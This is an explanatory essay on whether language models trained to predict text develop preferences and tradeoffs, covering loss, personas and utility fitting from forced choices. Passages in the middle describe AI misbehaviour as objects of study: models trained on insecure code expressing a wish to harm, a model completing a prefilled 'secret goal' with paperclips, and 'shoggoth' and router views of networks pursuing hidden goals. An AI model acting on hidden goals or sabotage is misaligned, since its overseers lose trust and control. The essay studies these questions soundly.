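# Do language models trained to predict text develop preferences that involve tradeoffs?

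## What it would mean for a text predictor to have preferences

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers turn such networks into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers who offer these assistants a choice between two outcomes or two tasks usually find that they choose certain options again and again. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) claims that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow. Whether this pattern of choices amounts to preference, and whether a network could acquire preferences merely by learning to predict text, depends first on how the prediction works and what counts as a preference.

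### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. In a toy vocabulary of four words, the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all four.

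P(all) = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.9 + e^0.1 + e^−0.5) = 3.32 / 7.49 ≈ 0.44

The other three words get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

During training, the network's error is measured by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over an enormous body of text. The formula has no term for whether a continuation is true, kind or good for anyone, so any preferences that arise from prediction are a by-product.

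When a model generates text, the user can set a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, while the ranking of the four words stays the same. How often a model picks an option therefore depends partly on a setting outside the network, so a model can pick one option much more often than the others without strongly preferring it.

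### Base models, assistants and personas

A network that has had only this training is a base model. It treats an instruction as just more text to continue, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with a small Ministral model. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model given a question followed by the word "Answer" may do the same. The wrong answer would still be a good prediction of the text.

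Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by training the model on instructions paired with good responses, computing the loss only on the response. They then collect pairs of responses in which people, or models standing in for them, have marked one as better, and train the model to make the better kind more probable, often by reinforcement learning. These comparisons are called "preference data", which can be confusing because the preferences are the raters'. Whether the model develops preferences of its own is a separate question.

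Neither kind of training produces just one voice. A network that predicts novels and forum threads has to predict what many different people would say next. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the example of a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what each character wants. A persona is a character like these, whose words the model produces. The default Assistant that users talk to is also a persona, and on one view any preferences belong to it rather than to the network.

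### Preference, utility and tradeoff

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison in which someone ranks X above Y. The ranking belongs to whoever makes it, so it differs from a statement that X is better.

A commuter can take the train or the bus to work, and the train is twenty minutes faster. She takes the train when the fares are equal and when it costs £1 or £3 more, but at £5 more she takes the bus. Her choices show a tradeoff, because she gives up money to save time, but only up to a switch point somewhere between £3 and £5. If that point is £4, her exchange rate is £4 for twenty minutes. Her neighbour takes the train whatever it costs. He has a preference too, but his choices don't show him weighing time against money. If a survey asked each of them to choose once, at equal fares, both would choose the train, and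 their answers wouldn't show this difference.

A utility is a number assigned to each option so that higher numbers predict which option a person chooses. Any other set of numbers in the same order would predict the same choices. Such numbers exist only if the choices are consistent. The main requirement is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The encyclopedia gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of numbers fits these preferences. If she will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers, a dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps and collect ten cents each time.

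For language models there is a tempting short cut from logits to utilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe two investments in a prompt and require the model to reply with the single token A or B. A question of this type, which makes the model pick one of the listed options, is a forced choice. The softmax rule fixes the odds:

P(A) / P(B) = e^((u_A − u_B)/τ)

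Here u_A and u_B are the logits of the two letters and τ is the temperature. The same formula appears in economists' random utility model, where a person picks the option with the highest sum of utility and random noise. The logits correspond to the utilities.

The match proves little because it holds exactly for every network that ends in a softmax, even one with random weights. The logits are also scores for the letters "A" and "B" in one particular prompt. A logit can be treated as an investment's utility only if the score follows the investment when it moves from option A to option B. Buchanan and Foster accept that the architecture does not guarantee the conditions for a stable preference, and they test those conditions one by one.

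### Three claims of rising strength

The statement that language models have preferences can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

Saying that a text predictor has preferences may mean only that its choices follow a regular pattern, which a ranking or a set of utilities can summarize. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense, defining preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. Behaviourist economists also think a preference is just a pattern in choices. The claim that a model's choices fit a ranking is modest, since even philosophers who insist that real preferences are states of mind accept that plants, machines and institutions can behave in ways that fit one.

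A stronger claim is that an internal state of the model encodes how favourable each option is, and that this state helps to cause the choice. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) illustrate the difference with Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. The ordinary explanation is that Franz wanted coffee and believed that the office had none. A behaviourist treats this as shorthand for how Franz behaves, while a mentalist thinks the want is a real state, as real as an electron, though nobody observes it directly. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists, and one of their reasons is that the evidence available to a science can grow. It has already grown for language models, since researchers can record the activations inside an open network and change them during a computation. Experiments can therefore now address a good part of the old dispute.

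Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, say that such an experiment should look for an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how favourable an option is to the model in its current context. A descriptive representation instead encodes what the option is. To count as evaluative, a state must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, its value for a task must change when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and intervening on it must change what the model chooses. A merely descriptive state would fail the second test. For example, a state that encodes "this is a maths problem" will predict the choices of a model that favours maths, but it won't change if a new prompt turns the model against maths.

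The most demanding claim is that the preference affects behaviour outside the question that revealed it. A man might say in every survey that he prefers opera to football but spend every Saturday at football matches. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher Stalnaker's view that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Wang and colleagues' experiments go some way towards this standard, because the twenty assistants had to carry out the task they picked, but the choice and the task were still part of one exchange. A preference with wider effects might change how much effort a model puts into a task it would have avoided, or where it steers a conversation. Evidence that a state inside the network causes the answer to a forced choice does not establish that the state affects any other behaviour.

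None of these claims implies consciousness. Wang and colleagues speak of dispositions to leave open whether models are conscious, and Marks and colleagues call it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences. Philosophers disagree about how desire relates to consciousness. On some accounts, desire partly consists of dispositions to have conscious experiences, so all three claims could be true of a model that has no desires.

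### What "stable" requires

A model with preferences should rank options the same way when irrelevant details change, such as the wording of the question or the order of the list. Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models, including assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic, using menus of investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models' choices were transitive or very nearly so, and they rejected investments that had both a lower expected return and a higher risk. But moving an investment to another place on the menu could change how much a model valued it, and adding a plainly inferior third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the first two to the other. The rankings still held up fairly well, and these shifts affected choices only when two options were close to equal.

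Studies of tradeoffs try to measure the amount at which a model changes its answer. At that point the two options are by definition equal, so list order and irrelevant alternatives have the most influence there. Wang and colleagues, who found large position effects in several assistants, randomise the order and correct for the effect in their fitted scores. This corrects the ranking, but the individual choices still depend on position as much as before.

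Some shifts in choice are compatible with stable preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange, because she would no longer be taking the last piece of fruit. People also seem to construct some of their preferences when asked, influenced by how the question is framed, so requiring perfect invariance would imply that humans lack preferences too. Stability is a matter of degree, and it is more useful to compare the size of a preference with the size of the effects that ought not to matter.

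Personas make it harder to tell whether a preference belongs to the network. Gilg and colleagues measured the task choices of Gemma-3-27B, a post-trained model from Google, first as the default Assistant and then under a prompt that had it play an evil character. The two sets of utilities had a weak negative correlation (−0.15). To draw a conclusion about the network, we need a ranking that holds across characters, because one that holds only for the Assistant supports a conclusion only about the Assistant, even if it survives every rewording.

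### Where a pattern came from

Whether a pattern counts as a preference is a separate question from whether prediction alone produced it. Developers could use post-training to give a model a preference that is regular, has an internal cause and affects all of the model's behaviour, while a pattern learned from web text could be just a habit of phrasing.

Most published choice experiments use assistants, which cannot settle where preferences originate because post-training may already have changed the answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show how large the change can be. They took the base model Llama-3.1-8B and a set of survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They then trained eleven copies on reworded versions of the questions, with answers that ranged from all Republican to all Democratic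 in steps of ten percentage points. Among the replies that matched either party, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the copies. Testing only one copy would therefore reveal almost nothing about the base model's politics. Buchanan and Foster similarly fine-tuned an open model to preset levels of financial risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. Both results show that post-training can create a preference, but they don't establish how many of the preferences in ordinary assistants came from it.

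Wang and colleagues suspect that developers did not intend many of the preferences that assistants show. They note that training often rewards models for doing tedious work, yet assistants choose the shorter version of a tedious task more readily than the shorter version of a creative one. Nothing obvious in training explains a dislike of real-estate work either. But unintended preferences may still be side effects of post-training, so this argument does not show that they come from learning to predict text.

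The direct way to find out is to test base models, but they do not reliably choose an option when asked to. Liu and colleagues had to begin every course of training with example answers to teach the model to reply with an option number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. The experimenter supplies the start of a sentence, such as "My favorite animal is the", and reads off the probability of each animal as the next word. These probabilities are exact but hard to interpret, because a model that has learned how people usually finish that sentence will favour popular animals whether or not any state inside it ranks animals as better or worse. Chan and colleagues, who study reasoning, warn that a base model's right and wrong answers are both by-products of plausible continuation, and that findings on base models may not carry over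 to assistants. The difficulty is greater with preferences, since there is no correct answer to check against.

"Prediction alone" can also include training meant to shape a model's behavior, because developers choose the text. Some developers end pretraining with a phase on selected material, known as mid-training. Anthropic has used such a phase to train on fictional stories and other descriptions of AI systems that behave admirably. After this phase, a model has still learned only to predict text, so it counts as a base model, but its developers chose some of that text to shape the assistant it would become.

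## What training on prediction should produce in theory

Developers can choose which text a base model learns from, but whatever they choose, the loss measures how closely the model's probabilities match what comes next in that text. It does not depend on what happens in the world after the model makes a prediction. Many researchers conclude from this that a pure predictor should have no preferences of its own. The same reasoning implies that it should be good at reproducing other people's preferences, which an experimenter could easily mistake for the model's.

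### What the loss rewards

Suppose that 70% of the people who write "In the morning I always drink" go on to write "coffee", and the other 30% write "tea". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

If the network gave coffee a probability of 0.99 and tea 0.01, its average loss would be about 1.39, because its loss would be very high whenever a writer chose tea. Giving each 0.5 would reduce the average to 0.69. The true shares give the lowest average loss, so a network that favoured coffee more than the writers do would have a higher loss, and training would remove the excess.

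In general, the average loss in a given context has two parts:

average loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

Here q is the distribution of what authors write next and p is the model's prediction. The entropy H(q) measures how unpredictable the authors are, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures the mismatch between q and p and is zero only when they are identical. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) prove in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a model with the lowest possible loss matches the authors' distribution at every position, whatever the network's architecture.

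Pretraining also gives the network no practice at causing outcomes. The text already exists, so predicting "coffee" doesn't change the next sentence or anything outside the text. By contrast, when a network learns chess by reinforcement learning, its moves affect the result of the game, which determines its reward. Marks and colleagues point out that such networks can acquire goal-directed behaviour starting from random weights, with no human games to copy.

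Several contributors to an online discussion, *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, rejected the claim that a language model wants the likeliest next token, saying it confuses a training signal with a goal. Once developers freeze the weights after training, the loss has no further effect on what the model does. The claim also misdescribes the loss, which is lowest when the model assigns the right probabilities, not when it overstates the probability of the likeliest token.

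The argument applies to an ideal predictor reading text that resembles its training text, and Riechers and colleagues limit their proof to that case. A prompt where the only allowed answers are A, saving a coral reef, and B, curing a disease, may resemble very little that anyone has written, so a low loss on ordinary text doesn't determine how a network will answer it. Real networks also don't reach the minimum loss. A bias toward one option that appears only in rare contexts adds almost nothing to the average loss, so training may never remove it.

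### Authors who disagree and authors who agree

An ideal predictor's choices can look incoherent even when every author it learned from is consistent. For example, a text corpus might have three equally common kinds of author, who choose between apples, bananas and cherries. ABC authors rank apples first, then bananas, then cherries. BCA authors rank bananas first, then cherries, then apples. CAB authors rank cherries first, then apples, then bananas.

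With no context, the predictor gives each choice a probability equal to the share of authors who would make it. ABC and CAB authors choose apples over bananas, so that choice gets 2/3. Bananas over cherries also gets 2/3, from the ABC and BCA authors, and so does cherries over apples, from the BCA and CAB authors. These preferences form a cycle, known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. No set of utilities fits them, and a dealer could exploit the predictor's answers just as the stamp dealer exploited the collector.

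Context changes the picture, because earlier choices in the text rule out some of the authors.

| Choices already in the text | Authors who fit | Apple over banana | Banana over cherry | Cherry over apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ABC, BCA, CAB | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Banana over cherry | ABC, BCA | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Banana over cherry, cherry over apple | BCA | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After two choices, only a BCA author could be writing, so the predictor reproduces that author's ranking exactly. Its probability of choosing bananas over apples has risen from 1/3 at the start to 1. Real authors are less consistent. If each of them departs from their own ranking in one choice out of ten, the same two choices make it 82% likely that the author is BCA, and the predictor gives bananas over apples a probability of 0.75.

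Riechers and colleagues argue that any good predictor must narrow down the source of a passage in this way if its training text comes from several separate sources. In their example, one source is about Harry Potter and another is about Willy Wonka, and the early words of a passage show which source to expect for the rest. They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences with known statistics. During training, the loss at each position approached the theoretical curve.

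The design of a choice experiment therefore strongly affects whether the answers are transitive. If a researcher puts the three fruit questions to the ideal predictor in separate prompts and samples an answer to each, the answers form a cycle one time in three. At a temperature close to zero, they do so virtually every time. If she asks the questions one after another in a single text, with the earlier answers in view, they never form a cycle, because each answer narrows the range of authors who could be writing. So prediction alone would produce transitive answers within one conversation.

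Answers to separate prompts can also be coherent if the authors share the same preferences. Suppose every author gives apples a utility of 2, bananas 1 and cherries 0, and chooses by the softmax rule. Authors then choose apples over bananas 73% of the time, bananas over cherries 73% and apples over cherries 88%. The ideal predictor gives the same three probabilities. A researcher who fits utilities to its answers will recover the authors' utilities with a perfect fit, even though the predictor has no preferences of its own about fruit.

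Tradeoffs can arise in the same way. Suppose half of all commuters stop taking the faster train once it costs £2 more than the bus, and the other half stop at £6. The predictor will always pick the train when the difference is below £2, half the time when it is between £2 and £6, and never when it is above £6. A smooth curve through these answers puts the switch point at £4, although no commuter switches there. A good fit or a clean switch point is therefore not enough on its own to show that the network itself has a preference.

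### Why prediction requires models of what people want

To answer the fruit questions well, the predictor has to keep track of who is writing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested whether a network learns to do this without being told to, using an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network only to predict the text of 10,000 such articles, so it was a base model.

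The network then generated articles, of which 31% fitted an author with the first set of beliefs, 33% fitted one with the second, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for authors with the first set of beliefs, it produced their kind of text 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent opinion about anything in the encyclopedia, but its internal state represented an author's opinions and controlled what it wrote.

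Andreas extends the argument to desires with a standard philosophical model of action. In this model, an author's beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be together produce an intention, which produces a sentence. The training text contains only the sentences, but a network that can infer the beliefs and desires behind them will predict the next sentence better. If a passage begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would think.

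*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar case for values. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values stay the same, so a network that infers those values can use them to predict both kinds of writing.

One of the clearest examples is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without access to the star ratings. As Andreas recounts, one of its 4,096 units came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Holding the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. This base model therefore had an internal state that encoded how favourable an opinion was and helped cause the output. The opinion was the reviewer's, so a researcher who finds such a state in an assistant still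 has to establish whose evaluation it is.

Andreas's evidence about desires is weaker. It comes from a test in which language models from before ChatGPT answered questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, and 58% were truthful with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor who wanted to tell the truth. The models may have represented the professor's desire, but the prompt could also have raised the score by making a more accurate style of text more likely.

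### The simulator and its characters

If a network represents what many different people want, we need to distinguish those people from the network. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) do this using the idea of a simulator, which comes from a 2022 online essay. The simulator is the base model together with the procedure that samples tokens from it. When it runs, it produces simulacra, the characters whose words appear in the text. They argue that a simulacrum can appear to have preferences and goals if the role-play is convincing, but that the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions".

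Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model may name a teapot, and if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. They think the model treats characters the same way, keeping open a range of possible characters that the conversation gradually narrows. On this account, a base model that names its favourite film has not looked up a favourite. This can be tested by regenerating the answer and checking whether the model names the same film.

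Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. With a sum over possible authors z, the probability of a reply u in a context c is

P(u | c) = Σ P(u | c, z) × P(z | c)

The model works as if it first drew an author from those who fit the context and then drew a reply from that author. In the fruit example, P(z | c) starts at 1/3 for each kind of author and ends at 1 for BCA. Kang and colleagues note that a short description, such as an age and an occupation, fits many people. Two runs from the same description can therefore produce people with conflicting tastes even if the model makes no error. A long life story fits far fewer people. Their formula describes an idealised predictor, but they found that base models, unlike assistants, assign human dialogue about the same probability as dialogue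 the models generate themselves.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) stresses that a base model is more likely to produce some characters than others, so even with almost no context it could show a definite ranking, the one held by the people who most often write that kind of text.

Critics doubt that the distinction between simulator and character settles what the network is like inside. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir argues that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk, so an AI that predicts human text need not resemble humans. Simplicia replies that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that a network could predict the answers to modular arithmetic problems without doing modular arithmetic.

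Whether training on prediction produces preferences depends on whether preferences are more like drunkenness, which a network can predict without being drunk, or more like arithmetic, which it has to do to predict the answer. To predict someone who weighs money against time, a network has to compute the tradeoff in some form, as it would a sum. But it may not have the preference itself, since it would compute the opposite tradeoff just as readily for another character. Shanahan and colleagues concede that this distinction matters somewhat less in practice when a character can send emails. A system that only role-plays acting for itself can have the same effects as one that really does.

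### From many characters to one Assistant

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model applies this picture to assistants. It holds that post-training refines one of the network's characters, the Assistant, by adjusting how the network models that character's personality, beliefs and preferences. Each training example serves as evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who would respond that way. For instance, a network that learns to insert security holes into code may also start to express a wish to harm people, because a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious.

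Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality in their formula largely independent of the context. The same character then answers every new prompt, and preference cycles that came from mixing many authors should disappear. Post-training would thus make the Assistant's preferences consistent, while much of their content could come from the people and fictional characters in the pretraining text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may value things that nobody intended.

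A test of Claude Opus 4, a post-trained model, shows such an inheritance. Marks and colleagues asked it what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its "secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". They consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, but it is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. The model apparently completed the sentence with a secret that an AI character would be likely to have.

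### Could the network have goals of its own?

The persona selection model does not settle whether the characters account for everything an assistant does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this and say they are unsure which is best.

The shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is at one end of the range. It treats the Assistant as a mask and the network as an alien creature behind it, with goals of its own. The network could bend the Assistant's behaviour towards those goals, as an actor playing Hamlet could make the prince call for higher pay for actors. It might do so only in situations very different from its training, so years of ordinary conversations would not rule the view out. The best reason to take the view seriously is that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as in chess, and developers are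 using it more and more. Predicting what many different people write is also a different task from being one of them, so a network that does it need not resemble a human mind.

At the other extreme is the operating system view, according to which the network is a neutral simulation engine with no goals of its own for the Assistant to serve, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. Marks and colleagues give a good argument for expecting this result. Pretraining has already built flexible machinery for simulating characters who pursue goals, and in almost all post-training dialogues, a humanlike character could plausibly give the desired response. Adapting that machinery is simpler than creating a second source of goals, much as evolution modified the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

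On the router view, the network has a limited kind of goal, which comes from how it selects characters. If developers trained an assistant to keep users talking, the network might learn to predict which character each user would find engaging and play that one. The system would pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it. This mechanism could be very simple, which makes the router view easier to believe than the idea of a hidden alien mind. The goal would also be easy to guess from the training, and every reply would still sound like some character.

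Marks and colleagues compare these views with several observations, mostly of post-trained models. In one, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's message. The model continued the text as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file, as a base model might, and wrote no poem. They count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since we might expect a network with its own goals to pursue them outside the Assistant's turns as well.

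Another experiment suggests the opposite. A user says that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks the assistant gets. Heads means a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, such as a probability puzzle, and tails means one it dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water supply. The user's turn breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias appeared across fifty versions, which combined five liked and five disliked tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's turn. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave each side about 50%.

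Each view can explain the biased coin. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences. Defenders of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. The network may instead have learned to tell stories in which events go the Assistant's way, in which case the bias belongs to the plot rather than to any character. The base model's even odds suggest that it lacked the Assistant's preferences, but it could have had others, because the researchers used tasks that the post-trained model liked or disliked.

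Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it was given a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax to continue, even though the text contained no user or assistant. Post-trained networks also contain some internal features that their base models lack, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. Both findings count against the idea that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. Marks and colleagues judge that the observations as a whole do little to decide between the views.

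### What the views predict for base models

The disagreement is mainly about what post-training adds. On the operating system view, a base model should choose as the authors who fit the context would. Its ranking should change when the character changes, and it should show no preference when no character is choosing, as in a coin toss. The router view leads to the same predictions for base models, because Marks and colleagues expect the selecting mechanism to develop during post-training. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a 2025 research proposal, likewise says a base model has no reason to identify with any of the people it predicts. Its author thinks lasting values could form during post-training and could differ from the Assistant's.

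Only an extreme form of the shoggoth view, which Marks and colleagues mention in a footnote and set aside, attributes goals to the base model as well. If it is right, the model should favor the same things across characters, genres and formats, more than the writers of its training text would. Training on prediction limits this bias but doesn't rule it out. If writers split evenly between two options and the model gives one of them 55%, its loss in that context rises by only about 0.005 nats. A network that predicted well only as a means to another goal could have a perfect loss on its training text, and that goal could affect its output only on unfamiliar prompts.

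The test is complicated because different characters may draw on some of the same internal representations of preference, which could make their choices lean the same way even if the network had no goal of its own. Gilg and colleagues examined whether characters share representations in this way in a post-trained model. It is even harder to establish where a goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on models that deceive, points out that the same behaviour can always be explained by an objective that came entirely from outside the model, through its training and its prompt, and that no existing experiment on deception resolves this. For a base model, researchers can at least look for a lean in cases where they know how often authors choose each option, because they can then measure any departure from prediction directly.

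## Forced choices between outcomes and the utilities fitted to them

Researchers seldom know how often the writers of a model's training text would have chosen each option, so in most studies they start from the model's own answers. They collect its choices between many pairs of outcomes and look for a set of utilities that would explain them. Mazeika and colleagues introduced a version of this method in February 2025 that several recent studies use. The current debate about whether language models have values began largely with their results.

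### From answers to utilities

In each prompt, Mazeika and colleagues described two states of the world, labelled A and B, and asked the model to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. For example, one option might be that the model receives a kayak, and the other that global poverty falls by 10%. They sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1, then swapped the options and sampled ten more. If a model picks the fall in poverty nine times in one order and six times in the other, it has picked it in 15 of 20 answers, or 75%. A model that always answers "A" picks each option 50% of the time, which the method counts as indifference.

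Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take a lot of compute. The procedure starts with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits provisional utilities to the answers. It then picks new pairs whose utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, and fits again. Comparing a kayak with an asteroid strike would add little information, because the answer is easy to guess. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a similar scheme with 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, but reads the probabilities of the two answers directly from the network instead of estimating them from sampled answers.

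The utilities come from a model of choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². For each answer, the chooser draws a utility for each option from its curve and picks the option with the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

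where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76. The model should pick x 76% of the time. With variances of 4, the same difference in means gives only 64%. A computer adjusts the means and variances of all the outcomes together until the predicted percentages come as close as possible to the observed ones. To test the fit, researchers hold back some pairs and check whether the model usually picks the outcome with the higher fitted mean.

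These utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. Saying that one outcome has twice the utility of another is therefore meaningless unless someone fixes a zero point. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving the outcome "no change" a utility of 0.

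A difference in utility measures how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, and only indirectly how much higher it ranks that outcome. Suppose a model always picks $100 over $1 and always picks a cure for Alzheimer's disease over $1. Both rates are 100%, so these answers don't show which difference is larger. The sizes of the fitted differences therefore depend on comparisons with other outcomes where the choice is closer, and on the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve.

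### Exchange rates

An exchange rate is the amount of one good that an agent values as much as one unit of another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that values one environmental unit as much as two tokens of money. In that paper, each extra unit of a good adds as much utility as the last, so the rate stays two to one for any number of units.

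Mazeika and colleagues used a different curve. They fitted utilities to outcomes that each consisted of some number N of units of a good, such as lives saved in a given country, and then drew a logarithmic curve through the utilities for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The constant b is the utility of a single unit, since ln 1 is 0. The slope a measures how much the quantity matters. Multiplying the quantity by ten adds 2.3a to the utility, whether the quantity goes from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000.

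Setting the utilities of two goods equal and solving for the amounts gives their exchange rate. Suppose good X has a slope of 1 and both goods have b = 0. If good Y also has a slope of 1, one unit of X is always worth one unit of Y. If Y has a slope of 0.5, then ln N_X = 0.5 ln N_Y, so N_Y is the square of N_X.

| Units of X | Equivalent units of Y if its slope is 1 | Equivalent units of Y if its slope is 0.5 |
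|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

A statement such as "ten of these are worth one of those" therefore holds at every quantity only if the two slopes match. When they differ, the rate depends on the quantity used to compute it.

Even with matching slopes, a large exchange rate can mean either that a model strongly favours one group, or that it favours the group slightly and its choices depend little on the number of people saved. For one life in group X to be worth ten in group Y, the two values of b must differ by 2.3a. If a is 1, the difference is 2.3, and with variances of 1 the model would save one person from X rather than one from Y 95% of the time. If a is 0.2, the difference is only 0.46, and the model would save the person from X only 63% of the time. It would also save ten people from Y rather than one person from Y only 63% of the time.

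### What Mazeika and colleagues found

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, chose more decisively and more consistently. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three questions are cycles. In larger models, the fitted utilities were also better at predicting choices that hadn't been used to fit them.

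*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88% for every model on each of the four subjects, so the basic pattern is very likely real.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the fitted utilities had structure that a ranking alone would not guarantee. One test used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, a chooser that maximises expected utility should give the lottery a utility of 1. The fitting procedure doesn't enforce this, since it treats the lottery as a separate outcome. The fitted utilities were closer to the expected utilities in more capable models. This was also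 true when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

Another test examined whether models value some states as a means to others. Each of twenty scenarios had two starting states and two endings, and one starting state was more likely to lead to the good ending. For example, working hard might make a promotion more likely. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states more closely matched the value of the endings they tended to produce. When the researchers reversed the connections, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the match disappeared. The models may therefore have relied on what they had learned about hard work and promotion rather than on the probabilities in the prompt.

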